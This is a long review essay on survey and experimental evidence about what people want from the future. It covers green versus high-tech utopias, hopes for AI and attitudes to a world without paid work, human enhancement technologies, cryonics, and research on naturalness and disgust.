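People also expected the Green city to be nicer in ways its description never mentioned. When liking for the two cities was held equal, people in the first experiment expected more warmth, peace and fairness in the Green city, and fewer unpleasant feelings. They rated the Sci-Fi city as less warm than their own everyday lives, but did not rate its inhabitants as clearly more or less competent. This matches the folk theory that technology increases skill but reduces warmth.

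### Liking a future and working for it

The 2020 paper contains two separate claims, and the evidence for them differs. Summarising it as showing that people prefer sufficiency to abundance misses this distinction.

The first claim, that people like the Sci-Fi city less, has clear support from the larger experiment but not from the smaller one. Even in the larger experiment, the Sci-Fi city's average rating was slightly above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Opinions varied widely, and many participants liked it a great deal.

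The second claim is that the Sci-Fi city motivates people less. In the first experiment, the two cities produced nearly the same average desire to change society. Among people who imagined the Green city, those who liked it more also wanted change more and were more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Among those who imagined the Sci-Fi city, liking it more made no detectable difference to either. But how much people liked their city was not randomly assigned. People who love a green future are often environmentalists already, and would have wanted change and given money without reading the description.

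The firmest evidence comes from the second experiment, where people who had imagined the Green city said they were more likely to sign environmental petitions or take similar steps than people in the other two groups did. There is little reason to expect a story about robots to have that effect. The nearest equivalent for the Sci-Fi city was a set of questions about improving the economy, and neither city clearly changed the answers. Fernando and colleagues accept that they may have missed the kind of motivation the Sci-Fi city produces, and suggest testing for it with donations to groups that promote space exploration or cultured meat.

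The second experiment also leaves the role of liking unclear. According to the paper, the Green group was coded as 1 in the analysis. Under that coding, the printed coefficients imply that liking mattered less for the Green city than for the Sci-Fi city, which is the opposite of what the text reports. The researchers may have swapped the codes, since the same table gives a negative coefficient for the Green city's effect on environmental action, even though average action was higher for that city.

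People can strongly want a future and still do nothing to bring it about. Those who picture the Sci-Fi city may expect engineers to build it, or may think the world is heading there anyway. The last row of the table supports the first explanation. Low motivation is therefore poor evidence that people would refuse such a future if offered it. It suggests instead that campaigners and petitions will represent the Green vision more fully than the Sci-Fi one, even where the public likes both.

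The two descriptions also differ in too many ways to show whether sufficiency itself appealed to people. The Green city has wildlife and clean air, while the other has robots in every home. Participants who preferred the Green city may have liked the trees and put up with the limits. Fernando and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their 2019 review that people are attracted to a world with limits on material comfort. To test that, researchers would need to describe the same green city twice, once with just enough for everyone and once with plenty.

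### What people imagine when nobody describes the future for them

*Greens or space invaders* covers only the two utopias its researchers chose. In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022) studied the visions of ordinary people in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most people's visions were modern green, primitivist, futurist or religious. All four types appeared across the countries, though some were more common in certain countries. A survey that offers only a choice between nature and technology leaves out people whose ideal society is organised around faith.

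People on both the left and the right imagine ideal societies. *Utopianism and Politics* (Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven American and Australian datasets from 2015 to 2023. In the United States, liberals and conservatives both thought about ideal societies somewhat more than centrists did. In Australia, the habit was more common on the left, but the newer data were closer to the American pattern.

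Imagining a better society may make people act, but this is less certain than the early experiments suggested. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) reported that people who wrote about their ideal society became less satisfied with their real society and keener to change it, with no sign of escapism. But the order mattered, and people who thought about the present first and their utopia second became less keen on change, perhaps because they finished on a pleasant daydream rather than on the obstacles.

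Later results are mixed. *What could be?* (Lizzio‐Wilson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Bird and colleagues in which imagining an ideal future left supporters of climate justice less exhausted but no more likely to act, which looks like what Levitas calls compensation. It also cites work by Daysh and colleagues, who found that imagining an ideal future raised hope and reduced fear. Hope encourages action, but fear can too, so the two changes worked against each other and the direct effect on climate action was inconsistent.

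Lizzio‐Wilson and colleagues ran four experiments with Americans who held a position on inequality, climate change or guns, and found few significant effects. They then examined the 509 people who had done the imagining exercise. They expected three groups, one for each of Levitas's three functions, but found only one of these, people whose hopeful visions went with a wish for change. A second group was ambivalent, and a third described ominous futures, even though the researchers had asked everyone to imagine a society that had solved the problem they cared about.

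## Material abundance, work and what people hope AI will provide

Researchers wrote the Sci-Fi utopia for their participants to imagine. When people describe their own wishes for AI, about nine in ten ask for something in their own lives, often some relief from work. It is harder to tell from polls whether they would want a life with no necessary work at all.

### A magic wand

The largest collection of such wishes comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with an account on its website to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. Claude conducted the interviews in 70 languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports the results.

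Claude asked a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to each reply. The main question about hopes was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude later assigned each person a single category for what they wanted most.

| Category | Share | What people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | AI does the routine tasks, they do the harder and more valuable ones |
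| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Growth, better health or emotional support |
| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and mental load |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income or security without the usual constraints |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty, climate or inequality |
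| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting or expanding a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | A personal teacher |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Help making art, games, music or books |

Many people first talked about productivity, but some answers changed when Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible. For example, a wish to automate emails became a wish to spend more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that working faster with AI had let them "cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks" the previous Tuesday.

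Without the follow-up, Claude would probably have classified many of these people under professional excellence, so the 11.1% for time freedom depends on how far the interviewer pressed. The follow-up also makes this kind of answer likely, because hardly anyone wants faster email for its own sake, and people asked what it is for will name some other goal. Still, they could have said they would take on more clients, and plenty of people did want to build a business.

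Putting each interviewee in a single category also hides a lot of overlap. Half of all interviewees mentioned saving time as a benefit of AI, more than four times as many as Claude placed under "time freedom."

The largest category in the table is about doing better work, although The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* described the most common answer as something close to "give me my life back". That description holds only if life management, time freedom and financial independence count as one wish, as they do in Anthropic's own summary. Together they total 34%, against 28% for professional excellence and entrepreneurship combined. But much of life management is help with planning and organisation, which people also need at work. If life management is counted as work instead, the totals are 41% for work and 21% for getting one's life back.

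### How the interviews shaped the answers

The interviewees were active Claude users who found it worth using and agreed to talk about it. That probably helps explain why 81% said AI had already taken a step towards their vision.

Asking what AI would do "for you" also favoured personal wishes over social ones. One participant posted a transcript, *Interview with Claude* (2025), in which the interviewer began by promising questions about "your vision for AI's role in your life". Someone who cares a great deal about world poverty could easily answer such questions by asking for help with scheduling.

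Claude was involved at every stage. According to Anthropic's description of the tool, Claude drafts the interview guide for researchers to refine, conducts the interviews and helps analyse them. If it tends to read a wish for family time into vague remarks, it will do so across all 80,508 interviews, and the large sample won't correct the error. Having people independently code a few hundred transcripts would show how often they agreed with Claude. Interviewees may also have been more positive about AI because an AI was interviewing them.

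Finally, Claude asked about hopes before concerns. It raised concerns by asking whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", which invites people to think of threats to the wish they have just described. Anthropic accepts that the order may have led people to focus on the positive and put less effort into later answers. They still raised an average of 2.3 concerns each, most often unreliable output (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

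### Hopes and fears from a list

A second Anthropic project reached people who don't use its products. For the first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents came from YouGov's opt-in panel, so the published margin of error of 0.6 points is little help in judging how accurate the results are.

YouGov showed people 17 possible hopes for AI and asked them to pick their top three. Forty-eight percent chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and making life easier tied at 23%. Therapy and reducing loneliness came last.

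Cures for disease were a much rarer wish in the interviews. Only 9.4% of interviewees mainly wanted AI to solve any of society's problems, though health was the most common subject in that group. The samples differ, but the difference in questions probably explains more of the gap. A healthy person asked what they would do with a magic wand may not think of cancer, but will find it hard to leave out when it is on a list beside "making life easier". The list shows which benefits people rank highest once they have thought of them.

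Therapy and loneliness ranked low because few people put them ahead of curing Alzheimer's. The ranking doesn't show that people object to those uses, and in the interviews, 16% mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI.

YouGov used a different format to ask about fears. People flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone above the lowest point as worried. By that measure, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation.

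Anthropic warns against comparing the figures for hopes and fears, which were collected differently, so 64% and 48% don't show that Americans fear AI more than they hope for anything from it. Each person could choose only three of the 17 hopes, so the shares can't add up to more than 300%, an average of under 18% each. There was no such limit on fears, and someone only slightly uneasy about all 20 harms counted toward every total. As a result, even the least common fear, shared by at least a quarter of people, scored higher than the third most popular hope. The two could have been compared if the survey had also asked people for their top three fears, or had them rate the hopes on the five-point scale used for fears.

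The same caution applies to comparing the two projects. Only 22.3% of the Claude users raised jobs and the economy, but they had not been shown a list. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) notes that its interview figures reflect what people happened to mention and need checking with direct questions.

### A world without paid work

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, while 5% expected more.

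Few people seem to look forward to the free time that AI could bring. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked 12,000 Americans about a world where AI and robots do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that younger people and non-voters were the most likely to say that being free to pursue their interests would be a good thing, but fewer than 30% of them said so. The idea that jobs provide dignity and purpose had strong support. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, takes this as a reason for the government to guarantee jobs.

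An older survey had a similar result. In May 2017, Pew Research Center asked adults about a future in which robots and computers could do most of the jobs people do now. The sample was 4,135 adults, according to *Many Americans Want Government To Moderate Use of Job-Killing Robots* (Darrow, 2017). Quartz's *Americans want big government help* reports that 64% expected people to have trouble finding meaningful ways to spend their time. However, they were predicting how people in general would fare, and many may have thought they would manage well themselves.

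Some people dislike the idea of a world without jobs because they would miss the work, including the skill, the colleagues and the feeling of being needed. Others worry about how they would pay the rent. A reliable income would remove much of the objection only if most people are in the second group.

### Losing the pay or losing the job

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans what the government should prioritise to protect people from job losses caused by AI. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 54% chose creating jobs and 17% chose direct income support, while 15% wanted neither and 14% were unsure.

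However, the options were "good-paying" jobs and enough money for people to "meet their basic needs". Anyone who cared only about income should have picked the jobs, so the result doesn't show whether people love work or merely prefer a good salary to a small allowance.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, dismisses the whole report as a Democratic messaging document. The report's final results slide does measure which videos about AI win support for Democrats, which is a good reason to read the wording closely. But party loyalty can't explain the preference for jobs, because Trump voters shared it by 51% to 13%.

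The Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, two nonprofits that want the gains from AI to reach the people who need them most, found a closer result. TIME (2026) reports that 39% of their respondents preferred a guaranteed income and 9% had no preference, which leaves 52% who preferred work. In the same survey, 40% thought their job was likely to be automated within ten years, but only 21% thought it should be. Gina Neff, who studies technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, told TIME that people have more confidence in getting ahead through work than in an AI economy providing a good and stable income. She also pointed to the meaning and connection people find in work.

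Blue Rose measured the distrust Neff describes. It asked 2,716 people about leaders' claims that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone, and 56% distrusted the claims while 36% trusted them. People who don't believe they will share in those gains have good reason to keep a job, whether or not they enjoy it.

Guaranteed income is also more popular when people don't have to choose between it and jobs. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters about several programmes funded by a tax on AI companies. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, had 59% support, and job creation had 74%. In a 2017 Gallup poll, 48% supported and 52% opposed a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The difference between the two polls may come from the wording, since the Data for Progress question specified that AI companies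 would pay.

These percentages mean little without an amount. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, observed that a basic income could mean $50,000 or $15,000 a year. Self-interest also seems to affect support. *They’re Coming for You!* (Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson, 2023) studied 3,600 people on Mechanical Turk and found more support for a basic income among those who expected machines to take their own jobs.

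### When the income is secure

For decades, the General Social Survey has asked Americans with jobs whether they would continue to work if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked for the rest of their lives. Typically about seven in ten say they would. This is better evidence of attachment to work than any of the polls on jobs and basic income, because the question removes the financial reason for working.

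Saying they would keep working is still only a stated preference, and some people may say it because it sounds respectable. Those who mean it are imagining a world in which everyone else still has a job. If they stopped, they would miss, among other things, company during the day and a good answer when strangers ask what they do. If nobody needed a job, other activities might provide both, or people might feel the loss more because they would have nothing to go back to.

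Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* shows how closely people connect income and purpose. In April 2026 the polling firm asked voters what people should do to earn a living and feel they have a purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work, and nearly 1,000 replied in their own words. The most common theme was work that depends on human connection, such as nursing, teaching and therapy. Many others recommended the skilled trades, and one woman asked whether everyone was supposed to become a landscaper. The question asked about income and purpose together, which encouraged people to name a job that would provide both. Some still separated the two by proposing a basic income that would leave people free to do what fulfils them.

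Parisi (2025) reports in *Anthropic Interviewer Explores Claude Users' Views About AI* that, in an earlier Anthropic study of 1,250 professionals, the general workforce wanted to hand over routine tasks but keep those central to their professional identity. In the Public Record, nearly half of Americans wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks they thought AI did best, such as research and data analysis. This could reflect pride in the work, or fear that a manager who sees AI doing it will stop paying a person to do it.

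Claude users gave a similar mix of answers when Anthropic (2026) asked them to "dream big" about an economy shaped by AI in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, careers that still mattered or new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs and leave them more free time. About a third wanted the gains widely shared. Anthropic analysed responses from about 9,700 regular users, of whom only 12% were women and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so these results can't be generalised to the public.

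The first two hopes are compatible if people work less but don't stop. Blue Rose left out that possibility when it asked people to choose between new jobs and direct payments. Asking about a three-day week at full pay would give an option to people who like their job but don't want to work forty hours, and would show how many of those who reject a world without work would welcome working much less.

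Answers to another Blue Rose question suggest that people don't object to unearned income as such. Ramamurti reports that when Blue Rose asked who should own the robots and AI systems in a world where they do almost all paid work, the most popular answer was that every citizen should own an equal share. Even among Trump voters, broad sharing was more popular than private ownership. If those shares paid dividends, everyone would receive the same sum without working for it, which would amount to a basic income. Yet the same poll found more support for a jobs guarantee than for a basic income. People may want both a job and a share, or they may feel differently about money they are entitled to as owners and money the government hands out. A split-ballot experiment could test the second explanation by asking half the sample about a "basic income" and the other half about a "citizen's dividend"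 of the same amount.

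## Changing human bodies, minds and lifespans

Human enhancement means using technology to raise people's abilities or lifespan beyond what health requires. Many people like the idea of greater abilities but not the means of getting them. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement*, 47% of Americans would be excited about techniques that let some people process information far more quickly and accurately, but 78% would not want a computer chip in their own brain for that purpose.

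Pew has run two large surveys on enhancement. Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac (2016), in *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance’ Human Abilities*, report on 4,726 adults who answered online or by post in March 2016. They read about three future technologies:

- editing an embryo's genes to give the baby a much lower lifetime risk of serious disease
- implanting a brain chip to give healthy people "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information"
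- transfusing synthetic blood to give healthy people much greater speed, strength and stamina

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) surveyed 10,260 members of Pew's probability panel in November 2021. Pew kept gene editing and brain chips from its earlier survey but replaced synthetic blood with robotic exoskeletons, which workers would wear to lift heavy objects.

| Enhancement | Enthusiastic, 2016 | Worried, 2016 | Would want it, 2016 | Would want it, 2021 |
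|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing for one's baby | 49% | 68% | 48% | 48% |
| Brain chip | 34% | 69% | 32% | 20% |
| Synthetic blood | about 37% | 63% | 35% | not asked |
| Exoskeleton | not asked | not asked | not asked | half at most |

Americans are evenly split on editing babies' genes, but many are unsure. In 2021, 30% thought its widespread use would be a good idea for society, 30% thought it a bad idea and 39% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby's genes* (2022). When Pew asked about people's own babies, 97% took a side, though some presumably had no settled view.

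The 2016 description may also have lowered support, because it included a warning that edited genes could pass to later generations and eventually change the population. The descriptions of chips and blood did not. When Funk and colleagues asked about gene editing whose effects would not be passed on, 34% found it more acceptable and 23% found it less so.

### Being worried and enthusiastic

In 2016, Pew asked people how enthusiastic they were about each technology and, in a separate question, how worried they were. For gene editing, 49% were enthusiastic, 68% were worried, and 30% were both. About 19% were only enthusiastic, 38% were only worried, and 13% were neither or did not answer. If the two feelings were unrelated, about 33% would have had both (49% of 68%), so enthusiastic people were only slightly less likely to be worried than respondents overall.

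These hopes and worries are compatible, since a person can look forward to healthier babies and also expect companies to sell the procedure too early. Of those surveyed, 73% thought people would use gene editing before anyone fully understood its effects on health, and 70% expected inequality to rise because only the wealthy would have access. Better testing and wider access would address those worries without a ban. In 2021, 80% wanted stricter testing for gene editing than for existing medical treatments.

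At least 16% of respondents both wanted gene editing for their own baby and were worried about it, since 48% wanted it and 68% were worried.

In 2021, Pew named six goals, such as better hearing or greater strength, and asked people to place themselves on one scale from excited to concerned, with "equally excited and concerned" in the middle. Two thirds were excited about preventing serious disease, 22% were in the middle and 11% were concerned. People with mixed feelings therefore counted towards neither total, whereas in 2016 they had counted towards both. The 2021 survey also described the goals without mentioning methods such as surgery or altering DNA. So although worry led in 2016 and excitement led in 2021, we can't conclude that Americans became more hopeful.

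### Treating illness and improving on health

People accept a technology much more readily for treating illness than for improving healthy people's abilities. Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants* shows that in 2021, 77% favoured using brain implants to help paralysed people move and 64% favoured using them to treat mental decline in old age. Only 25% favoured using them to let people search the internet by thought, while 42% were opposed.

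The pattern was similar for the other technologies. Pew Research Center found that 79% favoured exoskeletons for people with physical limitations, but 49% opposed them for recreation. 71% favoured using gene editing to treat a disease that a person already has, but 74% opposed using it to make a baby more attractive.

One explanation is that people draw a moral line between restoring health and exceeding it. Another is that they weigh the benefits. Walking again is worth far more than searching the internet without typing, and most people would accept more risk to get it. The Pew questions can't separate these explanations, because the treatments they describe also bring the largest benefits. A better test would compare a treatment for a trivial complaint with an enhancement that greatly improved people's lives.

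The answers on turning thoughts into text suggest that mentioning a patient also matters. Researchers had recently used an implant to do this for someone with a severe spinal injury, but Pew did not mention patients in its question. Only 32% were in favour and 34% were opposed. Many of the same people would probably have supported the device if Pew had described it as being for someone who could not speak or type.

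Preventing disease falls somewhere between treatment and enhancement. Pew classes gene editing that lowers a healthy baby's risk of disease as an enhancement, though many doctors would call it preventive medicine. The Catholic Spirit's *Pew: Most Americans skeptical of benefits of gene editing for babies* reports on a 2018 Pew survey of 2,537 adults, in which 72% said gene editing was appropriate to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth and 60% said it was appropriate to reduce the risk of disease later in life. The 12-point drop is small compared with the opposition to editing for looks, so most people seem to place prevention closer to treatment.

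### Control, permanence and the size of the change

People also prefer changes they can undo. In 2016, 51% said a brain chip would be less acceptable if its effects were permanent, and only 8% said it would be more acceptable. An off switch had a weaker effect. It made the chip more acceptable to 32% and less acceptable to 16%, while 49% said it made no difference. Permanence also had a weaker effect on views of gene editing, with 37% saying it would make the procedure less acceptable and 19% more, perhaps because parents who want to protect a child from disease would want the protection to last.

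In 2021, 59% told Pew that brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. Pew did not ask how many people would want such a chip, and someone who moves from "never" to "almost never" also finds the idea more acceptable. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, misread the result, telling Fortune readers that six in ten Americans would consider having a chip on that condition.

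Respondents to the 2021 survey reacted similarly to other conditions. Brain chips would be more acceptable to 53% if they did not require surgery, and exoskeletons would be more acceptable to 68% if users needed a licence. Gene editing would be more acceptable to 53% if doctors used it only on adults who could consent, but that would be a different proposal because it rules out editing embryos.

The size of the improvement also matters. For each technology, Funk and colleagues asked whether three levels of effect would be an appropriate use of technology or would take it too far.

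| Level of effect | Brain chip appropriate | Synthetic blood appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal to the person's own peak | 47% | 47% |
| Much better than the person's own peak | 39% | 37% |
| Far above any human known to date | 30% | 28% |

This resembles the moderation that Hornsey and colleagues found when they asked people about their ideal lives. But half the sample rejected brain chips and synthetic blood even at the lowest level, so for many people the size of the effect can't be the main objection. Everyone also answered for all three levels, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. Showing each person only one level would avoid this.

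Support for gene editing fell less. Of the respondents, 54% considered it appropriate if it made people as healthy as the average person today, and 42% did if it made them healthier than anyone has ever been. People seem more willing to go beyond existing limits for health than for strength or mental speed.

### Traits that feel central to the self

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) asked young, healthy people which traits they would take a pill to improve. They were more reluctant to change traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as how comfortable they feel with others, than peripheral ones such as memory. Presenting a pill as enabling people to be themselves, rather than as enhancing them, made them more interested in changing a fundamental trait. Their reluctance therefore depends partly on whether they see the change as replacing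 their real self or expressing it.

Pew's surveys can't properly test whether people are more reluctant to change traits central to the self, because they didn't ask about temperament or character. The abilities on its 2021 list were all fairly peripheral, and the share of people excited about improving hearing, strength, vision or mental speed ranged only from 41% to 47%. A threat to the self could still help explain why so few people want brain chips, since someone who would happily think faster may refuse surgery that might alter their personality. About half of those surveyed thought implants would cause unwanted changes to the brain "a lot" of the time.

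Choosing a child's traits differs from changing one's own, because the child has no existing self to protect. Three quarters of Americans oppose editing embryos for good looks, even though looks are peripheral to most people's sense of who they are. For children, whether the aim is medical seems to matter more than whether the trait is central to identity.

Parents may also be able to select embryos without editing them. In embryo screening, a clinic tests several IVF embryos and estimates how likely each is to develop certain diseases or traits. Predictions are weak for complex traits such as educational success, which depend on upbringing and on many genes that each have a small effect. Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked Americans about ways to raise a child's chance of attending a highly ranked college. More people were willing to use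 screening than gene editing, and more still were willing to use a test-preparation course. Since the goal was the same in each case, people were responding to the method, so we can't use a poll on editing embryos to estimate how many people would accept screening them.

### Living to 120

Slowing ageing is hard to classify as either treatment or enhancement. It could prevent many diseases, but ageing itself is normal. In Pew's 2021 survey, 41% were excited about treatments that would let the average person live decades longer, while two thirds were excited about preventing serious disease.

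In Pew Research Center's 2013 survey on living to 120, 66% of respondents expected longer lives to strain natural resources, and 66% expected scientists to offer life-extending treatments before fully understanding them. The treatments were fundamentally unnatural according to 58%, an objection people also raise to other technologies. But only 10% thought that having more elderly people was bad for society, and 63% said that medical advances that prolong life are generally good.

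In that survey, far more people said most others would want the treatments than said they would want them themselves. When Pew asked the same two questions about the other enhancements in 2016, the gap was much smaller.

| Prospect | Would want it | Think most people would |
|---|---|---|
| Living to 120, 2013 | 38% | 68% |
| Gene editing for one's baby, 2016 | 48% | 55% |
| Synthetic blood, 2016 | 35% | 44% |
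| Brain chip, 2016 | 32% | 36% |

One column shows what people want for themselves, and the other shows what they think most people want. If 32% of people want a brain chip, then most people don't, and 61% correctly said so. Americans therefore don't overestimate demand for every new technology.

People may have understated their own interest in longer lives. Wanting to live to 120 can sound greedy or afraid of death, and in 2013 respondents had to say so aloud to an interviewer. In 2016 they answered privately, online or by post. Alternatively, people may really believe that others want longer lives more than they do. Asking about life extension in private would help separate the two explanations.

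### Cryonics: interest and action

Unlike treatments to slow ageing, cryonics is already on sale, so researchers can compare what people say about it with what they do. Companies offer to preserve people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Some supporters think scientists might instead restore the mind digitally, a form of mind uploading.

Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra's *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (2021) analysed 1,478 valid responses, although its abstract says 1,487. The researchers recruited people in July 2020 through the classified advertising site Craigslist, offering a chance to win a $100 gift card. The sample was younger and poorer than the American public, and the advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", so it probably attracted people who were already curious. The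 researchers were affiliated with the European Biostasis Foundation, which works in cryopreservation, and one of their stated aims was to help promote it. They introduced the survey by explaining how the procedure works and saying that one provider had operated for 48 years, but they did not say that nobody has ever been revived.

Interest fell as the questions came closer to a commitment:

- 48% agreed that cryopreservation was exciting and that they intended to look into it.
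- 39% agreed that they would be interested in talking to a company about signing up.
- 20% said they had not signed up but were interested, when they could choose from several answers.
- 6% said they intended to be preserved when they died.
- About 1% both intended it and had taken any step to formalise it.

The 6% figure comes from about 17 people. If 6% of all American adults had the same intention, that would be roughly 15 million people, but Gillett and colleagues put the number of living people with arrangements at about 3,100. The unusual sample must explain part of this gap. Cost may explain some of the rest, since 39% gave it as a reason for not having signed up, even though 40% guessed a price below the usual range. The most common reason was that they had never thought about it before the survey.

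Surveys could underestimate how many people would use brain chips and gene editing, because some who say they don't want them might end up using them anyway. Someone whose colleagues all have brain chips might feel they need one to keep up, whereas refusing cryonics doesn't put people at a disadvantage at work. In Pew's 2021 survey, 60% of respondents expected most people to feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread, and 73% expected most parents to feel pressure to use gene editing.

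In Gillett and colleagues' survey, only 4% thought cryonics should be illegal, but 14% believed that most people would ban it. People overestimated opposition to cryonics, whereas they seemed to overestimate demand for living to 120.

People who wanted a longer life or wished to see the future were more interested in cryonics. These correlations were reported as significant but were only around 0.2, so each attitude alone accounts for about 4% of the variation in interest. Fear of death had no detectable link with wanting to look into cryonics.

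### Have attitudes changed?

Between 2016 and 2021, the share of Americans who would want a brain chip fell from 32% to 20%, and the share who called the idea meddling with nature rose from 51% to 63%. Interest in gene editing for one's own baby stayed at 48%, so a general turn against technology is unlikely to explain these changes.

The wording may explain much of the difference between the 2016 and 2021 results. In 2016 Pew Research Center described the implant as giving people a "much improved" ability to concentrate and process information, and in 2021 as letting them process information "far more quickly and accurately". Pew describes the two versions as similar but not identical. The 2021 version could easily sound more extreme, and in 2016 support for chips was nine points lower when the effect was far above any known human's abilities than when it was much better than a person's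 own peak.

In 2021, 43% of those who had heard of gene editing for babies called it a good idea, compared with 23% of those who had not. Familiarity may make people more accepting, as supporters of new technology often expect, but people who like new technology also read more about it. Awareness barely changed between the surveys, with 38% having heard at least a little about brain chips in 2016 and 37% in 2021, so the surveys can't show whether growing familiarity changes minds.

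There is little newer evidence. Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* (2024), published days after Elon Musk announced that his company Neuralink had put its first implant in a person, still relied on the 2021 answers. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* describes a 2026 survey of 500 American consumers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Despite the title, the 39% had only expressed interest in wearable sensors for sleep, focus or mood. These devices require no surgery, so the result can't show whether people have become more open to implants.

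Cosmetic surgery is an enhancement that has been available for decades, and Funk and colleagues found in 2016 that 62% of Americans called it an appropriate use of technology. Only 4% reported having had it, and 61% thought people were too quick to have cosmetic procedures for reasons that don't really matter.

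## Naturalness, disgust and attachment to the status quo

Most Americans in Pew's 2021 survey said brain chips would be meddling with nature. People who object in this way may have noticed something important that is hard to put into words, or they may be biased, reacting to a feature that has no bearing on whether the technology would be good. To demonstrate a bias, researchers have to change only that feature and show that people's answers change with it. They have looked for biases in people's preference for natural things, their disgust and their attachment to whatever already exists. Most of this research concerns food, investments and thought experiments, so it is only indirect evidence about attitudes to enhancement.

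### What makes something unnatural

People judge how natural a thing is more by its history than by its contents. In *The Meaning of “Natural”*, Rozin (2005) asked American students and people in the Philadelphia jury pool to rate how natural things were before and after a change such as freezing, domestication or genetic engineering. They rated a cocker spaniel as only modestly less natural than a wolf, although breeders have altered it enormously. Inserting a single gene lowered ratings far more, and it hardly mattered whether the gene came from the same species or from a plant.

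A simpler experiment at Philadelphia's main railway station kept the contents the same and varied only the processing. Ninety-seven travellers rated how natural spring water was on a scale from 0 (something like a plastic toy car) to 100 (something like a tree on a mountain nobody has visited). Adding a tiny amount of minerals and then removing it lowered the rating by about 30 points, as did removing minerals and putting them back. Among another 99 travellers, adding sugar to tomato paste and then removing it lowered the rating by about 20 points.

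Whether this is a bias depends on what the travellers assumed. Factories can leave traces of their processes in their products, and the questionnaire did not rule that out. In related research, Americans usually said they preferred natural products because these were healthier or better for the environment. But the preference largely remained when researchers told them that the natural and artificial versions were chemically identical, which is harder to explain as caution.

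People can also consider something unnatural and still accept it. The twice-processed water's ratings fell by about 30 points for naturalness but only 5 to 8 for acceptability. In Pew's 2013 survey, most Americans called life-extending treatments unnatural, but even more would have allowed them for anyone who wanted them.

People mind additions more than removals. *Are additives unnatural* found that people see milk with all its fat removed as more natural than milk with a little natural vitamin D added, although removing the fat changes the milk much more. They may judge changes to the body the same way, seeing a brain implant as less natural than an operation that removes tissue, but research on milk can't show whether they do.

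### Disgust and genetically modified food

Disgust keeps people away from rotten food and sources of disease. Some psychologists think people can also feel it toward a technology, particularly one that involves food or the body, and that it can lead them to condemn the technology without weighing its benefits and risks. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) asked 859 Americans from an online panel whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 who answered consistently, 64% were opposed, and 71% of these opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the benefits and risks. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) found that the share of opponents who held this absolute view was higher, at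 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France.

In the 2016 survey, people also read short stories, including one about a woman who eats tomatoes with genes inserted to keep them fresh, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted in general.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, replied that absolute opponents care a great deal about consequences. In their analysis of the same data, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in these opponents' moral judgments as disgust did. Scott and colleagues had themselves found that perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions much better than disgust did. But a single survey can't show whether disgust or perceived risk came first. Scott and colleagues point out that people may rate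 the risks higher because they are disgusted, in which case an analysis that separates the two would count some of disgust's influence as risk's.

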